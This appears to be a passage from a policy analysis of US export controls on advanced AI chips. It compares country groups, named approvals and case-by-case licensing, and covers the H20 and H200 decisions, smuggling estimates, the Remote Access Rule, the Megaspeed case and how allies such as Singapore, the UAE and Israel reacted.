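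BIS ended the arrangement in August 2025 without accusing the companies of breaking any conditions, and gave them 120 days to obtain licenses. It objected that no American-owned plant had the same privilege, which it called a "Biden-era loophole" that put American companies at a disadvantage.

This weakens the case for named approvals, which assumes that a company can keep its status by behaving well. Samsung and SK Hynix could not have protected themselves with better security or more careful records, because the objection was to the policy of approving them at all. The eight American companies on the UAE list are probably safer from this objection. G42, which must become a U.S. company by April 6, 2027 or apply to keep its status, is more exposed.

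BIS told the Korean companies fairly clearly that it intended to license whatever they needed to run their existing plants, but not expansion or better technology. According to Introl, a data center contractor, the two companies then received annual licenses. These let the plants keep operating, but the companies now have to reapply every year, even though chipmakers plan their equipment over many years.

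### Nvidia's H20 and H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the October 2023 performance limits so that it could sell the chip in China without a license. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it would need a license. BIS had published no rule requiring one, and most people learned of the change when Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold chips and commitments to suppliers. In July, Nvidia said that officials had promised to grant the licenses. In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales.

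The H200 reversal was larger. By the National Law Review's figures, the chip has a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100 and nearly seven times that of the H20. BIS had a policy of presuming denial for licenses to export chips this powerful to China. On December 8, 2025, eight months after officials blocked the H20, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. BIS changed its review policy the following month.

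The procedure was at least better the second time. BIS published conditions that applicants must meet, so sellers can prepare, which they could not do for the H20 decision. The sales must not reduce the chip production available to American customers, the Chinese buyer must have compliance procedures that include screening its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

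The legal basis for the government's share of the money is less certain. The government was to receive 25%, partly through a tariff on chips that pass through the United States for testing. Centre Law Group's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* reports that critics think this breaks the 2018 export control law, which prohibits fees tied to license processing, while supporters consider it a lawful tariff. If the critics won, the administration might lose interest in allowing the sales.

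A license gives its holder more certainty. Licenses generally last four years, although BIS can suspend or revoke one sooner. The uncertainty is mostly about whether BIS will issue the license and whether the policy will have changed by the time the next order is ready.

### One order at four dates

Suppose three companies each want 5,000 H100s, and each order has a combined TPP of about 79 million. The first is a locally owned data center operator in Singapore, the second is an American-owned company in Singapore, and the third is a company in Abu Dhabi that is not on the UAE's approved list. None of them has a Chinese parent or Chinese customers. A German-owned company in Germany serves as a comparison.

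| Buyer | December 2024 | Diffusion Rule as written | Mid-2026 | After November 19, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local owner, Singapore | No license | License; approval presumed up to the national limit | No license | License; case-by-case review |
| American owner, Singapore | No license | License, or validated status | No license | No license; seller reports monthly |
| Unlisted company, Abu Dhabi | License; approval presumed | License; approval presumed up to the national limit | License | License; approval presumed |
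| German owner, Germany | No license | No license; signed statement | No license | No license |

In December 2024, Singapore was in none of the D groups that triggered a license requirement, so the seller to the Singaporean operator only had to make sure that the buyer had no Chinese parent and that nothing else about the sale was suspicious.

Under the Diffusion Rule as written, the seller would have needed a license because the order was about three times the yearly allowance of 26.9 million TPP. Officials would have presumed approval, and the order would have used a tenth of Singapore's limit for 2025 to 2027. The operator could have avoided a license by spreading its purchases over three calendar years, since three allowances come to 80.7 million TPP, but the last chips would have been badly out of date when they arrived in 2027.

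By mid-2026 the operator was back where it started. The written regulation still required a license, but BIS was not enforcing it for Singapore.

The answer changed again on November 19. The seller now needs a license, and BIS will judge Singapore's government as well as the buyer. BIS has not published a limit on the order or a presumption of approval or denial. The operator is worse off than under the Diffusion Rule, when BIS at least promised approval until the national limit ran out.

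Sellers need the license when they ship the chips, not when they take the order, so a rule change between the two can affect existing orders. An operator that ordered in December 2024 for delivery in summer 2025 would have spent the first four months of 2025 planning for a requirement that then disappeared. One that ordered in August 2026 for delivery in December had three days' warning of the rule that BIS released on November 16 and that took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster mentions a 30-day grace period for some shipments already on their way, but this does not help a buyer whose chips are still at the factory.

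The Diffusion Rule was the only real threat to the American-owned company. The company could have avoided separate licenses by becoming a universal validated end user, but only if 5,000 H100s made up no more than 7% of its AI computing power worldwide. It would have had to own the equivalent of at least 71,000 H100s, which Microsoft could do easily but most companies could not. Otherwise it would have needed a license, like its Singaporean neighbor. Since November 2026 it has not needed a license, even if nobody has ever checked its security.

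The requirement to apply for a license has changed less for the Abu Dhabi company than for any other buyer outside Germany. It remained in place when the UAE moved to the group for close partners. But even with a presumption of approval, the company cannot predict when a license will arrive. G42 waited six months for one after the US and UAE governments announced their partnership.

The example gets harder if the Singaporean operator has Chinese customers. Under the Remote Access Rule, renting them more than about 758 of the 5,000 chips triggers a second license requirement. If a single Chinese company used more than 2,500 of the chips and the operator had no other chips in that data center, BIS's current reading of the headquarters rule would also cover the sale. The "no license" answer from December 2024 would then have been wrong from the start, although hardly anyone would have said so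 at the time.

### The method or the change of government

Country groups have been most useful for determining whether buyers need a license today, but even for that their record is inconsistent. For 18 months, the written rule was wrong about license requirements for most of the world, and a country's group is now a poor guide to them. Germany and the UAE are both in A:5, and Israel and Singapore are both in A:6, but of these four, AI chips need a license only for the UAE and Singapore, because BIS named countries individually, outside the groups.

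Country groups have given close allies lasting answers about their access to chips, but not countries in the middle, such as Singapore. The Diffusion Rule had the clearest procedure on paper, with numerical limits and deadlines, but no applicant ever got to use it. Buyers in the five newly restricted countries have been told much less about the procedure.

A named approval gives its holder a clear answer, since suppliers can ship without asking permission. The procedure for getting one is fairly detailed for validated end users and chip designers, but almost nonexistent for Emirati companies that want chips. Samsung and SK Hynix had their approvals for about two years, a short time for a factory, though they got 120 days' notice before losing them, much more than the Singaporean operator got.

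Case-by-case licensing has been the least predictable method in every sense. The outcome for the H20 changed twice within four months, and the government published no reasons or criteria. The H200 policy had a better procedure but has existed for less than a year. The main exception is the Gulf, where licenses have been consistently required, though waiting times have varied.

The change of government in January 2025 explains some of this. The Biden administration published the Diffusion Rule five days before it left office, and the Trump administration called the rule "ill-conceived." The Korean approvals were also a Biden policy. Outside chips, BIS in September 2025 rescinded a published Biden rule that had set a presumption of denial for civilian firearms exports to 36 listed countries.

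But a single administration made the H20 decisions, set aside the old limits on Southeast Asia and then wrote new ones. It also released the May 2026 guidance and, less than six months later, the broader reading of the headquarters rule. Policy also shifted under Biden, when buyers in the Gulf went from no license requirement to a license requirement in 2023 and then to a planned national limit in January 2025.

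The method's effect on predictability is hard to separate from that of the people using it. The Trump administration has relied most on individual decisions and has also changed its mind often, so the H20 might have had a similar history under a published rule. The strongest evidence that the method matters is that officials reversed themselves on the H20 in three months but took 18 to replace the Diffusion Rule, partly because a general rule has to work for every country.

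That difference is smaller than it looks, because BIS needed only a press release to stop the Diffusion Rule from operating. The 2018 law also exempts BIS from most of the public comment and court review that slow down other agencies and give companies time to adjust. Published export rules, whether they list countries or companies, are therefore much less durable than the word "regulation" suggests.

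Close allies have had steady access mainly because both administrations wanted to sell to them. Even their access was in some doubt in early 2026, because a draft rule that BIS later withdrew would have covered them too.

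## Which method catches diverted chips and rented computing power

A Chinese company that cannot legally buy Nvidia's best chips can still get their computing power in two main ways. Smugglers can bring the chips into China through another country, or the company can rent chips abroad and use them over the internet. A control that catches smuggling can miss renting entirely, though supporters of country groups, named approvals and case-by-case licenses each claim that their method works better.

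Court cases give the clearest picture of smuggling, though the claims described here are allegations rather than findings. In October 2026 US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business. Prosecutors allege that more than $300 million of its servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork about the final users, according to *5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper on tracking chips. In March of that year, prosecutors in New York had charged three people over servers made by the American company Supermicro. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* distinguishes the roughly $2.5 billion of servers that an intermediary allegedly bought in 2024 and 2025 from the roughly $510 million of shipments to China that prosecutors specifically describe.

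The Commerce and Justice departments say the Trump administration has charged 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*.

There are fewer court records of renting than of diversion, because most people thought renting was legal until BIS announced its broad reading of the headquarters rule in November 2026. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, cites press reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. The Chinese company Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for 15,000 B200s, which are Blackwell chips with a TPP of 36,000 each. Together they have as much computing power as about 34,000 H100s, and Japanese companies need no license to buy them.

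Smuggling is harder to undo than renting. Once the chips are in China, BIS cannot inspect or remove them, but the operator of a data center in Indonesia can cut off a customer whenever the rules change. Tan reports an argument for leaving rentals alone because Washington could keep the threat of a cutoff in reserve and American intelligence agencies might learn something from Chinese companies that use American cloud services.

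But a rented chip trains a model just as well as one the company owns. Tan noted doubts that individual renters had enough chips to matter, since INF Tech's 2,300 could adapt an advanced model but not train a new one. Those doubts look weaker now. The White House has since said that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand, according to the researcher Ryan Fedasiuk in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*.

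### How many chips reach China

The best-known estimate of chip smuggling comes from Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers sent between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The range is wide because they extrapolated from press reports and online listings. For example, they found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces but could not check whether the sellers had the stock they advertised.

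A newer estimate, *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many H100s), with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

Epoch estimated this number in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of sellers by each one's likely sales. The medians were fairly close, at about 530,000 and 700,000.

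The agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Epoch based its Chinese-side estimate largely on the CNAS method, and ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 also started from the CNAS figure. The export side depends heavily on two cases. Epoch's list of alleged diversions totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents, including 141,000 from the Supermicro case and 111,000 from chips missing at a Singapore company called Megaspeed. The total would fall to roughly 60,000 if the list counted only the $510 million of Supermicro shipments that prosecutors describe and left out Megaspeed.

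The adjustment for undetected smuggling matters even more. Epoch assumed that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of all smuggling, but thought anything from 10% to 80% was plausible. It based this assumption partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling.

Customs records provide a more independent check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. A smuggler has reason to hide a shipment from Malaysian customs but less reason to hide it from Chinese customs, because selling these chips is legal in China. At the price per unit of computing power that Epoch used for the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would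 correspond to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap may come from ordinary servers or from goods that the two customs agencies recorded differently.

SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure. It says its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). At 1.5 kilowatts per H100, that would be about a million H100s, and more computing power if many of the chips are newer.

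In one quarter of 2024, Nvidia attributed about 22% of its revenue to customers billed in Singapore, but only about 1% came from chips used there. International companies often handle invoices in Singapore and have the goods delivered elsewhere, so most of the difference may be legitimate. Because chips are often used somewhere other than where they are billed, officials can't find them by looking at sales records.

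None of these estimates reliably measures how much computing power is rented. Epoch excluded renting, and the public evidence is mostly a handful of reported contracts. Anyone comparing the controls therefore has a rough estimate of smuggling but almost no figures for renting.

### How the Remote Access Rule works

The Remote Access Rule of November 2026 addresses both diverted chips and rented computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule, unusually, as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided. The Commerce Department had earlier shelved a draft that would have restricted sales to Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Next Web's *The US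 is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*.

The rule combines several methods of control:

| Part of the rule | What it depends on | When a license is needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five-country requirement | Destination | Chips are going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and the recipient is not American or American-owned |
| Data center control | The data center's customers | A data center outside the United States gives companies from Macau or D:5 countries more than 12 million TPP |
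| Individual notices | BIS's judgment | BIS tells a company that it needs a license for particular goods, customers or destinations |

The five-country requirement targets smuggling. License applications and the monthly reports on American-owned buyers will together give BIS a record of legal sales to all five countries.

The data center control targets renting and applies almost everywhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s would exceed the limit, as would four of its newer GB300 racks. BIS counts separate sites together if they share work as a single system. American-owned operators are not exempt from this control, even in the five countries.

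A license can also become necessary long after the sale. Suppose a Japanese company buys 2,000 B200s for Japanese customers, which requires no license. A year later it rents 400 of them, totaling 14.4 million TPP, to a company in Beijing. The chips have not moved, but BIS treats the new use as a transfer within Japan, so the Japanese company has to get a license. Sellers must warn buyers about this in writing when they ship the chips without a license.

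The control depends on sellers finding out who their customers' customers are. A server company has to ask a foreign data center how it screens its clients, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls them. It must also consider whether customers in other countries train models for Chinese companies. If the data center can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

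BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems," which rank or suggest products and content for online shops and social media. The system must do nothing else, and the seller must report the arrangement. But the same chips could train a language model when they aren't making recommendations. Cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, as Tan points out, so compliance may be hard to check.

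The exception is also unclear because, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it conflicts with the preamble, which says that data centers serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a license.

The 90 days come from the transition period for data centers that were already renting more than the limit to restricted companies. These data centers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Tan reports that many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia had signed contracts for five to seven years. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that data centers without a license will "face future export restrictions," which points more clearly to limits on their next chip order than to a fine.

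The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five. BIS also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a downgrade in the country's status under US export rules.

The largest gap in the rule is in the United States. A chip in a Texas data center has not been exported, so the data center control does not apply to it. Tan had argued for closing the foreign and domestic routes together, since closing only the foreign one would give Chinese companies a reason to rent from American data centers. He thinks most of them have preferred foreign data centers because Washington can watch domestic ones more easily. That preference may limit the shift, but officials would be relying on surveillance instead of a license. The cloud rental bill that the House passed would have covered American data centers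 too.

### What each control would have caught at Megaspeed

Megaspeed, which rents out computing power, has become the best-known test of these controls. It was registered in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International, also the name of a gaming company in Shenzhen, and took its current name in March 2023, according to International Business Times Australia's *Megaspeed International*. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites.

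The smuggling allegation is based on the missing 50,000 chips. They may have gone to China, but some may have been in storage or left out of the count. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted. Megaspeed says it obeys US export rules, and it has hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that the hardware had left his country. US authorities have not disclosed any charges against the company.

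BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records, and in June it inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. BIS added the company and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

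| Control | When it applied to Megaspeed | What it would probably have caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| License by country | From November 19, 2026 | Very large orders, before the chips shipped |
| Headquarters rule | Only if the chips were for a Chinese-owned company and the seller knew | Little, unless sellers traced the owners |
| List of approved recipients | Never; there was no such list for Malaysia or Singapore | All purchases, unless Megaspeed passed the vetting |
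| Entity List | From November 23, 2026 | Later purchases only |
| Data center control | From November 19, 2026 | Large rentals to Chinese companies, but not missing chips |

A country control would have worked best at the start. If BIS had required licenses for Malaysia and Singapore in 2023, sellers would have had to tell officials that a little-known company wanted tens of thousands of chips. The missing chips alone would have been about twice Malaysia's ordinary national limit under the Diffusion Rule for 2025 to 2027.

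BIS might still have approved a license. In 2023 it presumed approval for buyers in newly controlled countries if they had no Chinese parent company, and Megaspeed could have shown officials real data centers. A license would have helped most if it had required inspections and officials had then counted the chips.

The headquarters rule would have been harder to apply. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, describes a network of owners who "may have ties" to China. If researchers could not confirm those ties from the company's records after years of scrutiny, a server salesman in 2023 was unlikely to do so.

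BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List roughly two years after opening its investigation, and Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, asked why it had taken so long. BIS could defend waiting for evidence, since listing an innocent company could ruin it. Nvidia's own check was faster, and the company acted about 17 months before the listing, but only after BIS had asked for its records.

Advance vetting would have put the burden on Megaspeed to explain its ownership. This is the case's strongest argument for approved lists, though a Malaysian list would have required a country control first.

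If the chips stayed in Malaysia and Chinese companies rented them, a license based on the destination might have caught nothing. The data center control would have applied to rentals above the limit, but it would not have detected chips that had left the building, and its customer checks would have relied on information from Megaspeed.

### Whether smuggling moves to the next country

The "whack-a-mole" objection to country controls is plausible because smugglers need little more than a company, a warehouse and a shipping agent, and they can set these up in another country. Fedasiuk supports the new rule but says it missed other markets that Washington may want to look at later.

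C4ADS has some of the best public evidence on diversion routes. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that it believes went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Indian buyers still don't need a license. BIS has required licenses for exports to Vietnam since November 2023, so some of these shipments may have passed through Vietnam after the requirement took effect.

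The shipments do not show that controls pushed smugglers from one country to another. Malaysia and India were both open for the whole period, so smugglers apparently used several routes at once. The sample is also very small compared with the $3.2 billion gap in the Malaysian trade records. Smuggling probably moves between countries, but nobody has measured how much, or whether the total falls when it does.

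Defenders of country controls can reasonably argue that the controls help even if diversion moves to another country. Setting up a new route takes time and money, and each one exposes smugglers to people who may report them. Rented data centers are much harder to relocate than warehouses because they need power and buildings. The authority to add countries could also shorten BIS's delay, which was three years for Malaysia.

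The burden on honest buyers is more certain, since a Singaporean university or a Thai hospital now needs a license. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That figure overstates the harm to honest buyers, because some of the lost or delayed business is presumably the Chinese rentals that BIS meant to stop.

Restricting rentals may also increase demand for smuggled chips. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train their models in China and run them in foreign data centers. To train in China, developers would have to make chips there, import them under license or buy them from smugglers.

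### Controls that depend on knowing the company

Entity-based controls avoid most of the burden on law-abiding companies in the same country, but they require knowing who is really behind each company. Fedasiuk notes that Brazil has less strict rules on disclosing who runs a business. A data center's records can be complete and still name a parent company that exists only on paper. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that BIS listed Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, with Megaspeed, and that Alibaba called the listing a mistake and said it had never diverted controlled chips.

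Sellers have also had weak incentives to look closely. Grunewald and Fist explain that criminal penalties apply only to willful violations, which gives companies a legal reason to check no more than they must. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that the seller knew, but has reportedly been reluctant to do so. The new presumption about data centers that withhold information is a good response, because sellers can no longer protect themselves by failing to get an answer.

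A chip seller's own conditions may not be enough to limit Chinese companies' access to rented computing power. In early November, before BIS issued the rule, Nvidia told data center operators that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. A data center with 10,000 H100s could have met that condition while renting 4,900 to Chinese companies, more than six times the new limit.

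Checks by sellers fail if the seller is part of the scheme. In both the Earthmade and Supermicro cases, prosecutors allege that people at American companies took part. According to Diario TI, the Supermicro indictment also describes replica servers that the defendants allegedly used to deceive inspectors. A license requirement would not stop a seller who is willing to lie on the application, though prosecutors could later use the false statement.

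The Entity List also has a political weakness, because it works only against companies that officials are willing to name. BIS added no companies to it between October 2025 and the Megaspeed listings, and The Korea Times cites a Reuters report that Washington had held off on adding the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

Defenders of company controls can reply that BIS's new rule still depends on those controls. A country license does not cover a large rental of computing power in Japan, where Tencent made its deal, so only a check on the customer can catch it.

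Case-by-case licenses can fill some of the gaps because officials can require inspections and monitoring, as they reportedly did with G42. But these conditions add little to the buyer's promise unless officials check compliance, and Grunewald and Fist counted only six BIS export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia.

### Data that would settle the argument

Data on the chips' locations would be the most useful. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes growing interest among US officials in technology that checks where a chip is. Grunewald and Fist proposed software that would let an owner prove that a chip is not in China, and suggested that BIS encourage it through license conditions. If BIS ran such checks in countries with and without license requirements, it could compare how many chips went missing in each, but it still would not know who was renting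 the chips' computing power.

BIS could start with simpler records. Grunewald and Fist want sellers to notify the agency of every export, reexport and change of ownership of a controlled chip. The Remote Access Rule will produce similar records for the five countries, but not for India or the rest of the world, where smugglers might turn next.

Customs records can test whether country controls reduce chip smuggling or only move it. If they only move it, the trade gap between Malaysia and China should shrink in 2027 while similar gaps open elsewhere. If they reduce it, the combined gap should fall. The effect is easier to study because BIS's requirements for all five countries began on the same day.

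Prices in China would provide a second test of the new controls. If the controls work, buyers there should pay more and wait longer. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 were not much more expensive than legal ones in the United States and took only weeks to arrive, while Epoch cites resale prices of 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. Prices could also rise because demand grew, or fall because licensed H200s and Chinese chips became easier to get, so prices would be informative only alongside data on quantities.

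For rentals, BIS would need to know how much computing power foreign data centers supply to Chinese companies. After February 2027, it will learn part of this from license applications and the reports on recommender systems. Data centers that stay below the limit, or hide their customers, will not appear in either.

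## How allies and partners have reacted

Foreign governments hold much of the information that BIS lacks about diverted and rented chips. Malaysian customs officers keep shipping records, and Singaporean police can question a company's directors. All three ways of controlling chips therefore depend on help from partners, and supporters of each say their method makes partners more willing to give it.

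Supporters of country groups expect close partners to value the status they share and other governments to try to earn it. Approving companies by name should let Washington supply a few of them in a country it does not fully trust, without offending the government by refusing them all. Under a deal, a partner can offer whatever it has in exchange for access, such as money, military help or a break with Chinese suppliers.

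A government that dislikes its treatment under the controls can complain in public, with few consequences for itself, bargain, usually in private, or stop helping, for example by turning away American inspectors or easing its own limits on sales to China. Since January 2025, partners have mostly complained and bargained. Singapore blames the United States for the best-documented failure of cooperation.

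### Complaints about the tiers

The Diffusion Rule put some EU members in the top tier and others in the middle tier. On January 13, 2025, the day BIS announced the rule, the European Commission published a statement by two of its members, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič. They said they were concerned about the limits on some EU countries and their companies, and they described the EU as an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. They had already shared these views with the Biden administration and hoped to discuss them with the next one.

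The Commission had a particular reason to object, because goods normally move freely inside the EU. A German company that sent several thousand H100s from Frankfurt to its own data center in Warsaw would generally have needed an American license, since US rules treat that as a reexport to a middle-tier country. A Polish company building a data center in Frankfurt would have needed one too, because it is headquartered in Poland.

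Poland's government criticized its exclusion from the favored group, and Switzerland's raised the matter with American officials. India and Israel also complained about being excluded, according to a May 2025 Carnegie Endowment article that called them natural allies of the Trump administration.

These governments had little to gain from changing their policies, because the rule offered no way into the top tier and a larger national limit was worth little before the limits applied. A new administration was also a week from taking office, so it made sense to complain and wait.

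It is unclear whether the partners' complaints led BIS to drop the rule in May 2025. One of its stated reasons was that second-tier status would have damaged relations with dozens of countries, which was roughly the partners' argument. But American technology companies were also lobbying against the rule, and the new administration had little attachment to a Biden policy, so it might have dropped the rule even if European governments had not objected.

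Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected a much worse reaction from allies if Washington restricted chip exports worldwide. They thought allies might limit joint research until they regained access to chips, or retaliate on unrelated issues. The Diffusion Rule does not test this prediction well because BIS never enforced it, so governments could still buy the chips in early 2025 and had less reason to retaliate.

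### The UAE's promotion as a diplomatic signal

The UAE, by contrast, welcomed its move to Country Group A:5 in July 2026. Its ambassador in Washington, Al Otaiba (2026), described the move in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* as a continuation of decades of cooperation. He noted that the United States had made the UAE a Major Defense Partner in 2024, a title it shares only with India. Ata (2026) reported in the Gulf News article *Major US boost for UAE* that the UAE was the first Arab country to enter the group.

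The promotion helped the Emirati government more than Emirati companies. BIS lifted restrictions on some American help with missile systems, and sellers can now use several more license exceptions for goods other than chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* cautions that private companies in fields such as AI and space may gain little until BIS approves them.

This outcome is fairly close to what supporters of named approvals promise. Washington honored the country but kept most of its companies off the approved list, and the ambassador still issued a grateful statement.

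The UAE is the only A:5 member that belongs to none of the four main bodies through which governments coordinate export controls. CSIS lists these as the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group (for chemical and biological weapons) and the Missile Technology Control Regime. India, by comparison, belongs to all but the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Before July 2026, another government could reasonably have guessed that joining these bodies was part of qualifying for A:5, though BIS had never said so.

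Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* reports that BIS justified promoting the UAE to Country Group A:5 by citing the defense partnership and Emirati support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the US military campaign against Iran. The UAE had also reaffirmed its promise to match its own AI projects with investment in American ones. BIS did mention Emirati commitments to protect US technology, but a foreign official would probably conclude that wartime help and investment count for more than membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. On that reading, the US granted A:5 status partly in exchange for this help and investment, which weakens the claim that published country groups reward governments for aligning their export controls.

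Other partners could find the result puzzling. Israel fought in the same war and remains in A:6. Saudi Arabia got the same chip allowance as the UAE in November 2025 but is still in D:4. There is no published standard that either government can appeal to.

Other countries in the region have gotten chips without being moved to a better country group. On November 23, 2026, the United States approved the export of 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar, another D:4 country, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). Up to 200,000 will go to American-owned data centers in Qatar, and the rest to QAI, the state-owned AI company. QAI's share is nearly three times what G42 got a year earlier, although the chips may not be the same model. It is also a third of the total, whereas the reported draft of the UAE agreement reserved a fifth for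 G42. Such deals can satisfy a partner that was passed over, but they also show other governments what they can ask for.

### Israeli chip designers

Israeli data centers can buy AI chips without a license, and Nvidia said on November 30 that its partners plan to use more than 200,000 of its processors in Israel by 2030. Israel's problem concerns chip design companies.

Holland & Knight pointed out that Israeli companies cannot get the temporary "authorized" status that the November 2026 rule accepts in place of full approval, so those that BIS had not yet approved faced immediate disruption. None of the 33 designers that BIS initially approved in January 2025 was Israeli.

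Suppose a start-up in Tel Aviv designs an AI processor that TSMC makes in Taiwan. The start-up has no Chinese owners and sells mainly to American cloud companies. Until a committee in Washington approves the start-up, TSMC now needs a license to ship the chips. An identical start-up in Warsaw or Abu Dhabi could use authorized status while it waited for approval, as long as it applied by the end of December.

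The difference comes from the country groups. Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, so it is not in A:1. The UAE is not a member either, but its designers qualify through A:5.

| Country | Group | Does a locally owned data center need a license for H100s? | Can a local chip designer be "authorized"? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | A:5 | No | Yes |
| UAE | A:5 | Yes, unless BIS has listed it | Yes |
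| Israel | A:6 | No | No |
| Singapore | A:6 | Yes | No |
| Saudi Arabia, Qatar | D:4 | Yes | No |

The two countries in A:5 are treated differently from each other, as are the two in A:6, so a government that worked to move into a better group could not be sure what it would receive.

The effect on Israel may be unintended. In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the tighter conditions were aimed at designers in places that need a license for AI chips, and Israel is not one of them. BIS could fix the problem by approving Israeli companies quickly, or by adding Israel by name to the places whose designers can be authorized, as it did with Taiwan. Israel's government and companies can formally ask for a change during the public comment period, which runs until about January 18, 2027.

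### Southeast Asia after the November rule

BIS released the Remote Access Rule on November 16, the day before Donald Trump attended a summit in Manila with the leaders of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries. BIS had just described four ASEAN members as posing a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. All four governments responded mildly.

Two Singaporean ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the rule and talking to affected companies, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. They were also discussing with American officials how to "facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies." BIS had already exempted American-owned buyers in Singapore. About 6,000 American companies operate there, so the exemption protects a good part of the city's technology business, but Singapore's own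 companies still have to apply for licenses.

Wong offered to help American officials check companies in Singapore and how they use advanced chips, according to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed*. He also repeated Singapore's earlier position that it does not enforce other countries' export controls, but wants companies there to comply with them and will act against those that use Singapore to get around them.

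The offer is valuable to BIS, which has few officers in Asia, but it covers a fairly small part of the problem. Wong said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. Those that do are the easiest to follow because the government tracks how data centers use them, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. American checks in Singapore could show whether Chinese companies were renting computing power there, but they would reveal much less about chips that a Singaporean company buys and installs in another country.

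Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, on November 17. They agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued "trusted access" to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026).

Two weeks later Jacob Helberg of the State Department tried to reassure the region. The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* reports that he praised Singapore's cooperation, said Washington wanted it to shape the standard for trusted AI data centers, and promised that "trustworthy entities" would keep their access. A list of approved Singaporean companies, like the one for the UAE, would fit both his promise and what Singapore's ministries had requested, but BIS has not set one up. Helberg does not run the licensing system, and he acknowledged that the Commerce Department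 handles export controls.

### Who has been helping whom

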